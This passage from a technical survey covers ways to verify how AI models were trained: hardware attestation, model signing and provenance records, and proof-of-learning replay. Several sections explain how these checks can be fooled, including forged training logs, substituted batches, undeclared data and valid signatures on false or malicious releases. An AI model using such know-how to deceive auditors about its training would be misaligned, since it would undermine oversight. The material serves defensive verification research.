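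Attesting to training added at most 0.32% to the training time, or 35 milliseconds on an 11-second run, and 0.01% or less for the larger models. Duddu and colleagues compare this with the same training already running inside an enclave, so the figures leave out the slowdown from the enclave itself and from doing without graphics processors (GPUs). Their larger text model, which has just under two million parameters, took about two and a half days (3,564 minutes) to make five passes over 37,500 film reviews.

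For single answers, the overhead ranged from 39% to 3,955%, because a hardware signature takes around 30 milliseconds and the smallest model takes less than one millisecond to answer. To reduce this overhead, the enclave can create its own signing key, have the hardware attest to it once, and then sign answers in software. With the smallest model, this still adds 0.88 milliseconds to the original 0.75, an overhead of 117% (the paper's table gives 1.17%). It also puts a secret key back into the enclave's memory, a weakness that exclaves avoid.

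### Datasets too large for protected memory

Laminator handled small classifiers. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The main difficulty was that large datasets don't fit into protected memory. The training program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, and whoever controls the disk could supply one version of the data for hashing and another for training.

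Their solution is to hash each record at the moment the program reads it and to multiply the results together, modulo a large prime p:

h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · … · h(dₙ ‖ n) mod p

The product is the same in any order, so random sampling doesn't affect it. Each record dᵢ is hashed together with its position i, which reveals whether the disk returned a different record from the one requested. This consistently adds 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. Training GPT-2 on a collection of books took 425 minutes instead of 401, while hashing the dataset once in memory added only a few seconds. Fine-tuning models of about four to eight billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. Preparing a dataset takes little time per record, so hashing adds proportionally more, and the total rose from 236 seconds to 379. As with Laminator, the baseline is a machine already in confidential mode. Chantasantitam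 and colleagues leave proofs for training spread over many machines to future work.

### Training records from a Trusted Platform Module

A cheaper option is to use the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most servers already have. It contains registers that software can extend but not freely overwrite. To add a measurement m, the chip replaces a register's value r with H(r ‖ m), so the register works like the last hash of a hash chain. As the machine starts, the chip adds hashes of the firmware, the boot program and important system files to its registers.

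*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a proof of concept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the startup Mithril Security. Their software, AICert, adds the training procedure, the data and the resulting weights to these measurements. The chip's signature then ties a bill of materials to one set of weights. This works with ordinary GPUs, but a TPM only measures what a machine loads and doesn't protect the running program from the machine's administrator.

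AICert covered only fine-tuning, not training from scratch. It needed publicly available data and an Azure account, and no outsider had audited it. Its hashes identify the training data but don't show that the data is harmless, and Aguirre and Millet later acknowledge that the project has yet to address detecting poisoned data. Their earlier statement that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) is therefore less accurate.

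### Attestation on AI accelerators in 2025 and 2026

Developers train large models on GPUs, so attestation on the main processor alone is of limited use. NVIDIA fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what a developer might attest to a regulator with such hardware, for instance that it didn't use a prohibited dataset or that total computation stayed below a threshold. The same paper calls the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation.

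NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* now include multi-GPU set-ups for both Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most useful figures on how much the protection slows training. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, compared training on eight GPUs in one machine with the protection on and off. For a model with 41 billion parameters, the protection increased the time per step by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. The slowdown was 11% for a second model with a different design and about 43 billion parameters. With 8-bit numbers, which speed up the arithmetic, the first model's slowdown grew to 24%. The entire slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic runs at full speed.

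Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds. They also did not measure training across several machines. The overhead could be higher there because confidential mode blocks the direct path that GPUs in different machines normally use to exchange data. NVIDIA announced its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026 and now lists the system's chips as in full production. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, so they would still span many racks.

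The fields of a GPU's own attestation, listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, cover such things as the driver, the firmware, the nonce and whether the check succeeded, but not training data. *C8s* (2026) explains that the GPU also has to be paired with a main processor that supports confidential computing and anchors the trust. Any statement about datasets and models comes from software that measures them, such as Laminator's, with the GPU's report attached to show where the computation ran.

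Owners of older GPUs can still get partial verification. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected main processor keeps the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy computation to an unprotected GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results to check them.

### Trust in the chip maker

A verifier who accepts such attestations has to trust Intel or AMD for the main processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. The verifier assumes that the chips isolate programs as described and that the manufacturers certify only keys held inside genuine chips. A manufacturer that certified a key held outside a chip could use it to sign valid attestations for training runs that never took place.

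The companies also run services that check the attestations. Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own and NVIDIA's, and a single request can cover up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA says its service collects each GPU's unique identity. A company buying a model may be comfortable with this, but a government that sees the manufacturer's home country as a rival probably won't be.

Researchers have published doubts about whether this hardware can withstand an owner with physical access to it, and the manufacturers reply that they did not design the protection for such access. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody mounts advanced physical attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope. Their guarantees are therefore more convincing when the trainer rents machines from a cloud company than when the trainer owns the data centre.

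### Where the data came from

Even with perfect hardware, attestation shows which code handled which bytes, but not where the bytes came from. If a city deletes every complaint about its housing office before training, VerifiableFL would still record the hash of the reduced file, confirm that the approved cleaning program processed it, and link it correctly to the final model. Laminator could correctly attest to the number of texts in the file and their range of subjects, but nothing would show that the complaints are missing.

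An outside certifier can fill this gap if it has its own access to the source. For example, the operator of the participation website could sign the hash of the full collection on the day submissions close, and the graph would then have to start from that hash. The operator's signature can be trusted only to the extent that the operator is independent of the city.

Attestation also covers only machines that take part in it. A trainer could run one attested job for the regulator and do further training on machines that sign nothing. Some proposals therefore add monitors outside the computers, such as devices on the data centre's network.

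## Signatures and provenance records on released models

A trainer can sign any finished model without special hardware, whereas hardware can attest to a training run only if the trainer uses it during the run. Since 2025, some companies have routinely signed the models they release.

### Signing the files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a format for model signatures and a free tool that implements it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing and checking a model works like this:

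1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
5. If the signer uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the signature also goes into a public append-only log.
6. After downloading the model, a user runs the tool again. It checks the signature, hashes the files and compares the results with the manifest.

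A manifest might contain these entries, with the hashes shortened:

```
weights-1.safetensors    4be1
weights-2.safetensors    09c7
config.json              d2f0
tokenizer.json           77aa
```

If the trainer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from an older one, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends one signature over the whole list of files. Users can still check only the files they need. For extremely large models, the tool can hash portions of a file separately.

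Signers can use their own long-term keys, but these can be stolen, so Sigstore does without them. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for about ten minutes. The signer signs the model and throws the key away. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that users usually check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they need a timestamp or a log entry showing that the model was signed within those ten minutes. Users also have to tell the verification tool which account they expect, because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature.

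CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. When OpenSSF launched version 1.0 of the tool, it complained that model hubs (websites for sharing models) give no indication that an upload matches what was intended during training. A signature made only at publication doesn't solve that problem, because it protects the files only on their way to the user.

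### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A", so the signer vouches for the claim.

| Kind | What the signer claims | Who would normally sign |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this hash | The trainer, or a hub that redistributes the model |
| Provenance | Model X came from process P with inputs I | Whoever ran the process |
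| Property | Model X has property P, such as a certain test score | The trainer or an outside tester |

Users can check an integrity claim themselves by hashing the files, and can sometimes check a property claim, for example by repeating a public test. A provenance claim is harder to check because the finished weights don't show which data went into them. The tool's own description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, is right about integrity but wrong about provenance when it says users can check for themselves that both kinds of claim are true, "rather than having to just trust the model trainer". In 2025, the format also had no working support for provenance claims, and its optional field for further information was not yet supported.

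### Binding inputs and process to an output

Software engineers have a standard way to write provenance claims. An in-toto statement names an output by its hash and attaches a set of facts about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines which facts describe how software was built. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, they include the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that ran it. For a fine-tuned model, a simplified statement could contain:

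```
output:     model 5e0c
process:    finetune.py, version 81f3, run by workflow W
inputs:     base model c94d, dataset a17b
signed by:  workflow W
```

If a second statement lists model 5e0c as an input to a compressed version, a verifier can follow the hashes from the compressed model back to the dataset. A pipeline's owner can also use in-toto to specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. The verifier then compares the signed statements with that plan. The hashes link statements as they do in VerifiableFL's graph, but the signer is usually an automated workflow under the trainer's control rather than a chip.

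AI bills of materials record similar information in the form of an inventory. The two main formats are SPDX, an international standard, and CycloneDX. Both began as formats for listing software components and now have versions for models and datasets. A bill of materials may not be signed. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that anyone can edit an SPDX version 2.3 file, including the hashes in it, and recommends signing the file.

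C2PA is a standard for signed records of how photos and videos were made and edited. Its guidance treats a model like an edited photo, with a list of ingredients. A fine-tuned model has two, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each checkpoint can have its own record, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. These records give a coarse version of the training log, without the individual batches or their order. The guidance also allows a trainer to document only the final model.

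C2PA also recommends separate lists of hashes for the training, test and evaluation data. If a file appears in both the training and test lists, a verifier can tell from the matching hashes without opening it. A reworded test question would have a different hash, so comparing hashes can disprove, but not prove, the claim that a model never saw the test set.

### Atlas: a chain across the model's life

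*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines these statements with trusted execution environments. The framework, developed at Intel Labs, covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. At each stage, a program called the attestation client signs a record of the inputs, operations and outputs, much as in VerifiableFL.

The client also puts the hash of each input's attestation into the new attestation. Suppose a cleaning step turned raw data into a dataset with hash a17b and produced an attestation with hash 6d20. The attestation for a model trained on that dataset then contains both hashes. If the cloud provider later wrote a different history for the dataset, the hash of the rewritten attestation would no longer be 6d20, and the verifier would detect the mismatch.

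All attestations and the expected hash of each file go into a public log based on Sigstore's. A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the files with the expected hashes. It then checks that the recorded hardware, software and operations were the right ones, and finally follows the chain as far back as its own rules require.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two models, BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test. Storing the results of earlier checks and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. They call these results preliminary and plan more extensive tests. The prototype relies on Intel processors, and they name GPU attestation as an open problem.

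Atlas treats cloud providers, hubs and trainers as possible cheats, but trusts the log operator, the verifiers and the hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the log lets verifiers detect undeclared inputs and deliberate omissions, but this can be true only of inputs that passed through a monitored stage. Like VerifiableFL's graph, the chain doesn't show what happened to the data before the first attestation. Neither case study included an attempt to cheat.

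### Allow, quarantine or block

Signed records are useful only if someone checks them before running the model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose doing this automatically at a "promotion gate", which every model, dataset or software package must pass before an organization trains with it or deploys it. They ask trainers to sign six claims about each run:

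- which datasets it used, in which versions, and how it sampled from them;
- the training scripts, settings files and code versions;
- the software libraries and system image;
- the optimizer, learning rates, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form;
- the type of accelerator and driver versions, also hashed;
- the start and end times, and hashes of the log and the finished model.

The claims are in-toto statements signed through Sigstore. A separate CycloneDX bill of materials covers the release itself, including the file format, any embedded code, malware scan results and the permissions the model needs.

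The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and provenance statements, and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows the item, quarantines it for human review, or blocks it, and records the reasons. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The release has no signing identity, and its file format can run code when it is loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the model then tries to contact an outside server during a trial run in a sealed-off environment, the gate blocks it.

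This is a four-page position paper, and Tan and colleagues have not yet measured anything. They plan to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious models from the Hugging Face hub, and models with backdoors. They would count an attack step as covered if it triggers at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless files matters just as much. They acknowledge that the gate can't reliably detect subtle backdoors.

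*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrates a simple check in which a computing cluster refuses a validly signed model because of the licence listed in its CycloneDX bill of materials. The check is reliable only if the publisher listed the licence truthfully.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes on its hub, the NGC Catalog, since March 2025. It signs each model just before publication. Users see a "Signed" badge and can check the signature with the OpenSSF tool. Users who follow the instructions download NVIDIA's certificate from the catalog's own servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers could supply a false certificate along with a false model. Users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice that it had changed.

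One of NVIDIA's screenshots shows the badge on Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed that copy and can vouch for the files it published, but it didn't train the model.

Google tested signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's account, and records the event in Sigstore's log. The article lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OpenSSF's format, but it also calls the work an experiment. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the tool is ready for integration into Hugging Face and the training frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, but this claim is about the tool's design and doesn't show that any of them use it.

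Registries for ordinary software are further along. The JavaScript registry npm introduced provenance statements in April 2023, and since July 2025 it has generated them by default for packages that use its automated publishing system. The Python registry PyPI made signed statements generally available in November 2024, but by default these record only who uploaded a file. Nesbitt also cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

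### Valid signatures on false statements

A valid signature on a released model, like one on a ledger entry in AF², shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. A trainer could validly sign the claim that it trained model 5e0c only on dataset a17b even if it had also used a second dataset.

An honest signer can still sign something harmful. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for image recognition. The project's own release workflow published the first malicious releases with valid attestations. The attackers then used a stolen access token to upload a later batch without attestations. The attestations correctly recorded where the first releases came from, which helped investigators separate the two batches, but a user who accepted every release with a valid attestation would have accepted the first batch.

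CoSAI expects users to decide which signers to trust, and to trust a signer less if one of its claims turns out to be false. It doesn't expect signatures to guarantee the truth. This approach works best for claims that someone will eventually test. A lab that signs an inflated score on a public benchmark risks exposure when others run the benchmark. Leaving a dataset out of a provenance claim is much less risky, since statistical tests for training data are unreliable and outsiders can't inspect the training run. An unknown publisher who is caught can also start again under a new account.

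Signing still makes misreporting riskier, because the trainer can't easily deny having made the claim if a leak or lawsuit later contradicts it. But a signed record of a careless training run would be evidence against the trainer, so CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

### Signatures age

A signature is reliable only while its cryptographic algorithm is secure. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency advised operators and suppliers of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA (2026) cites discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use, and tells operators to list the digital signatures they depend on and make sure they can replace algorithms again later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*,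 report that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new algorithms by the first half of 2027. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

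None of these announcements names the weakened algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for larger keys. Sigstore signatures on released models commonly use one of these curves, P-256. An attacker who could compute secret keys from public ones could sign a tampered model in a trainer's name, or forge a training record and date it to 2025.

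Old records can survive this if someone re-seals them in time:

1. While forging the old signature is still infeasible, an archive collects the manifest, signature, certificate and log proof, and hashes them together.
2. An independent timestamp service signs the hash and the date with a post-quantum algorithm.
3. A later verifier checks the new timestamp first and then the old signature. If the timestamp is from before anyone could forge such signatures, the old one still counts.

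For a large archive, one timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree can cover millions of records. The model files don't have to change, since the signature is stored separately. The trainer could sign the manifest again, but that would show only what the trainer says now, and a company that has closed can't do it. If the hash function weakens, the archive has to hash the original files again, so it must keep them. One example in C2PA's guidance still uses SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017.

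The archive also has to choose a new algorithm. PQShield's *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC* lists the signature schemes that the US cybersecurity agency accepts, including ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on structured lattices. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying that the results it published in November 2026 "lower our long-term confidence" in structured lattices, though they have no practical consequences today. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, so it is the more cautious choice for records that must last for decades. Its signatures are larger, at about 8 to 50 kilobytes, but that is negligible next to a 131-gigabyte model.

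US federal agencies have until 31 December 2031 to move signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum algorithms, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation*. Software bugs can undermine signatures much sooner. In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found that Sigstore accepted a faulty type of public key that made one fixed 64-byte signature valid for every message. An attacker who stole a login token once could get that signature timestamped and reuse it on new files forever. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it. The flaw also shows why a re-sealed record should cover the manifest as well as the signature.

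Hardware attestations age in the same way, and the NSA warns that the roots of trust built into devices may be difficult or impossible to update. A trainer may therefore need new chips to sign attestations with a stronger algorithm, but an archive can re-seal the attestations that the old chips have already signed.

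## Proof-of-learning: checking a training log by repeating parts of it

A verifier who relies on signatures or hardware attestations has to trust whoever controls the signing keys. Repeating some of the recorded training steps gives evidence that doesn't depend on a key. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a procedure for neural networks, and much of the later work on replay builds on it.

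Proof-of-learning is meant to settle two kinds of dispute. Someone who has stolen a model might claim to have trained it, or a contractor hired to do part of a training run might return made-up weights. In both cases the cheat wants to avoid the computation that training requires, so the method is designed to make a false log take at least as much computation to produce as an honest one.

### The log and the test

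During training, the trainer records:

- a checkpoint every k steps;
- which examples went into each batch;
- a hash of each batch's data;
- the settings.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The log includes hashes of the training data, so the trainer is committed to that data but can keep it private until the verifier asks for particular batches.

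The verifier first checks the starting weights θ₀. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the claimed distribution. In the experiments, a small image classifier failed this test after seven updates on average and a larger one after a single update, when both were still barely better than guessing. A trainer therefore can't easily pass off weights already trained on a test set as random ones. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

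The verifier then loads a checkpoint θₜ, runs the next k steps on the recorded batches and gets θ′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

d(θ′ₜ₊ₖ, θₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the noise threshold.

### The noise threshold

Repeating the training steps usually doesn't reproduce even an honestly recorded log exactly, because computers round, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,001. Software for graphics processors often picks the fastest routine for a calculation while it is running, which can change the order from one run to the next. These small differences carry over from each training step to the next.

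Jia and colleagues require the threshold to lie between two distances:

max ε(t) < δ < d_ref

Here ε(t) is the error when a verifier repeats an honest segment that starts at step t, and d_ref is the distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture and data. A verifier would reject honest trainers if the threshold were below ordinary values of ε(t), and would accept weights from an unrelated run if it were above d_ref.

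The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, for 200 passes over 50,000 pictures, or 78,000 steps. With ResNet-20, repeating single steps gave an error of about 0.1% of d_ref. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 95.5% of d_ref, almost the distance between unrelated models. The verifier therefore has to check short segments. Settings that make the arithmetic more repeatable reduced the error over the whole run to 57%, but they lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with ResNet-50.

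The error remains well below d_ref even with only one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many trainers save anyway. Jia and colleagues conclude that the log need not take up extra storage. But longer segments also take longer to repeat. If the verifier repeats one segment per pass, their formulas give these figures for ResNet-20:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training repeated | Share of the data the verifier sees |
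|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% | 40% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% | Nearly all |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% | All |

A log that needs no extra storage therefore takes as much computation to check as the original training, unless the verifier skips most of the passes. Even a verifier that repeats only one step in 390 sees a large share of the data, because it draws different examples from each pass. Storage is a bigger problem for large models. For a language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, 2,000 checkpoints would take 280 terabytes.

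Later systems set the threshold from measurements. In *SciCheck*, by Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier repeats segments of its own reference run to measure normal noise. It then measures the error of a submitted segment relative to how far the weights moved in that segment. *OVIG* (2026) calibrates its limit on the first 100 steps of a run, and few of the following 3,000 honest steps exceeded it. Errors are largest early in training, so a limit set there protects honest trainers but is looser than later steps need. In fine-tuning experiments, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the error stays small but grows with the length of the repeated segment.

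### Which steps to repeat

The verifier in the 2021 procedure sorts the updates in each pass by size and repeats only the largest. Honest updates tend to be small, since large ones make training unstable. In a log that joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jump at the join. Jia and colleagues made such logs and found that the jump was about as large as d_ref and far larger than any honest update. Checking one update per pass was enough to find it, whereas checking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

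This rule saves work, but a trainer can predict which steps the verifier will choose. Jia and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested adding random checks, which later systems use. Researchers have since used a fraction of the computation needed for training to produce false logs that pass the original test. Some of this work appears in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included all seven designers of the test.

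### Why nobody can guarantee the test

Jia and colleagues supported their procedure with experiments and a conjecture that working backwards from finished weights takes at least as much computation as training. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a procedure secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

One gap is how to set the threshold. Fang and colleagues prove that for any share of honest steps a verifier wants to accept, there is a minimum threshold that achieves it. But this minimum depends on the hardware, software, settings and current weights, and nobody has a model of the noise that would let them calculate it. There is also a maximum threshold that keeps false acceptances below a chosen rate. If the maximum is lower than the minimum, no threshold can meet both goals.

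As a practical improvement, they scale the threshold with the size of the update. If g is the recorded update and g′ the repeated one, the verifier accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This also limits the angle between the two updates. With α = 1, the value Fang and colleagues tried, the angle is always below 60°. The scaled threshold stopped every attack known at the time, but they don't claim it is the best possible.

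A verifier who checks only some steps also needs a reason to trust the rest. To guarantee that the whole log is valid, the verifier would have to choose steps that include at least one invalid step whenever the log contains any. Nobody knows how to choose these steps without checking everything. Choosing them by the size of their updates isn't enough, because size doesn't reflect how the steps depend on one another.

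It is an open question whether someone who already has the final weights can find a valid sequence of training steps that leads to them with less computation than training took. Fang and colleagues know of no practical attack that does this.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (August 2025) still described the weakness of replay-based checks as unfixed in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. In their alternative, the verifier constructs artificial data that would produce the recorded changes in the weights, then trains new models on it. If several parties claim a model, the one whose log leads to the most accurate new models counts as the owner. This could establish who trained a model without giving the verifier the training data, but it doesn't show which data the owner used.

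### Committing to the data order

A regulator who wants to know what data went into a model faces a more capable opponent than a court deciding who owns the model. The trainer has paid for the real run, has all the checkpoints, and may be willing to use extra computation to hide some of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests designed for this case. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier needs evidence that the log describes real training and that the trainer couldn't have found a second dataset leading to the same weights.

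To prevent a trainer from tailoring data to weights it wants to reach, Choi and colleagues have it commit to the order of the data in advance. The trainer hashes every example from d₁ to dₐ, appends a random number r of its choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

A public random number generator turns s into both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one document changes s, and therefore the starting weights and the entire order. The trainer therefore has to choose its data before it can know what the weights will be when training reaches a given example. The verifier can recompute s from the hashes alone, so it no longer needs the statistical test of the starting weights, which Choi and colleagues consider loose enough for a dishonest trainer to exploit.

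The random number r lets a trainer run several experiments on the same data, so the commitment doesn't reveal how many runs the trainer discarded. The dataset must also exist before training starts. New data can be added in large portions, each with its own s. But the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts at tasks become training data. Reinforcement learning is now an important part of training language models.

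### Testing what a model remembers

The verifier still has to check that the model really trained on the declared data. Repeating every run in full would require a government to spend as much on computation as all the developers it audits. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a passage x and weights θ, they measure it as

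M(x, θ) = average loss on held-out text − loss on x

where held-out text is text kept out of training. Suppose held-out text has an average loss of 3.20 at both checkpoint 6 and checkpoint 7, while the loss on a certain passage falls from 3.19 to 3.05. M rises from 0.01 to 0.15, which suggests that the model trained on the passage between the two checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Published checkpoints of the Pythia language models showed the same pattern, more clearly at one billion weights than at 70 million. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. A sample of 1% of each segment's data is enough for the test. The test and the check of the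 data order together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

The verifier can also estimate an upper limit on how much of a declared segment the trainer skipped. The verifier first finds the 10% of held-out passages for which M rose least between two checkpoints. If the trainer had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its passages should fall into the same low range. If only 1% do, the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment. In trials with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from the others. A high value doesn't prove that data is missing, because the estimate is only an upper limit, but it gives the verifier a reason to repeat that segment.

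The memory test can't find data that the trainer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. In another trial, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data, all of it code. The memory test missed both additions, but repeating the segment exposed them. An unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to repeat. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still escape both tests, so Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

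The claim that a model never saw a test set is somewhat easier to check, because the verifier knows the questions and can measure M for them at every checkpoint. But a benchmark may have only a few hundred questions, and M varies a lot between passages. The clear results come from averages over much larger samples than that.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists partial reruns and memory tests among the ways to check training logs under an agreement between states.

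### One model, two histories

A log can pass replay and still be false. In the simplest form of training, an update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. For a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 produce the same update as two with gradients of 1 and 5, so a trainer who used the first pair could log the second. If every batch that contained a certain example can be replaced by one without it, the same weights have two plausible training logs, one that includes the example and one that omits it.

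Thudi, Jia and colleagues raised this problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), while studying requests to delete personal data. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a company might have to show that its model no longer depends on that data. The company could leave the model unchanged and present a log of a second history that omits the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a log can show a history is plausible but can't formally prove that certain data was absent. For the same reason, a log can't formally prove that a model wasn't trained on test questions.

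How much this matters in practice depends on how closely a substitute batch can match the original, since it has to move each of a real model's millions or billions of weights by nearly the same amount as the original did. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the mismatch in four small models with up to 5.7 million weights. Replacing every example in a batch produced a mismatch at least 10,000 times as large as the ordinary noise. With bfloat16, a less precise number format often used for large models, it was still about 100 times as large.

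Replacing one example in a batch of 100 is harder to detect. With bfloat16, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than the noise. But the same example normally appears in every pass through the data, so the trainer would need a good substitute each time. Suliman and colleagues found much worse matches early in training, when individual examples still change the weights a lot. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that statistical tests can easily distinguish batches chosen to imitate a gradient from ordinary data. Under the commitment proposed by Choi and colleagues, substituting even one example would also change the required data order.

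The check depends on the verifier knowing how much noise to expect. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures errors of about 10⁻⁸ on its own graphics processor and sets the threshold there. An honest trainer who used a different model of processor might produce errors of up to 10⁻⁶ and fail the test. Raising the threshold to 10⁻⁶ would let the honest trainer pass, but it would also let a dishonest trainer pass with errors 100 times as large as before.

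### Requiring an exact match

A verifier could instead allow no error. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a different batch provably can't lead to exactly the same weights. A verifier can check these conditions quickly, and they held at every checkpoint sampled. Some of the same checkpoints had counted as forgeable by the criteria of earlier work. The results are compatible because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step.

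Suliman and colleagues point out that this proof covers only the known ways of substituting data. For the simple networks they analysed, infinitely many artificial batches may produce exactly the same gradient. Most of these aren't valid data, because a picture can't have a pixel value of −3 or a label that mixes several classes. They suspect that finding a valid batch would be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved it.

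A verifier can require an exact match only if honest replays match exactly. In Suliman and colleagues' tests, repeating the steps on the same hardware and software with a fixed order of operations gave zero error, but a different graphics processor gave different results. *ReplayAudit* (2026) has since achieved exact replay for much larger models, with 7 to 14 billion weights. All 2,100 fine-tuning steps it evaluated matched bit for bit, though the necessary changes to the arithmetic made each step 9% to 11% slower. Jia and colleagues decided against comparing hashes in 2021 because of rounding differences, but with exact replay a verifier can compare two hashes instead of two full checkpoints and doesn't need a noise threshold.

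## Exact replay and the settling of disputes: optimistic training and Verde

Exact replay is harder when the person repeating a training run uses different processors from the trainer, because the two sides then need a way to remove the rounding differences between their machines.

### Why the same sum differs between chips

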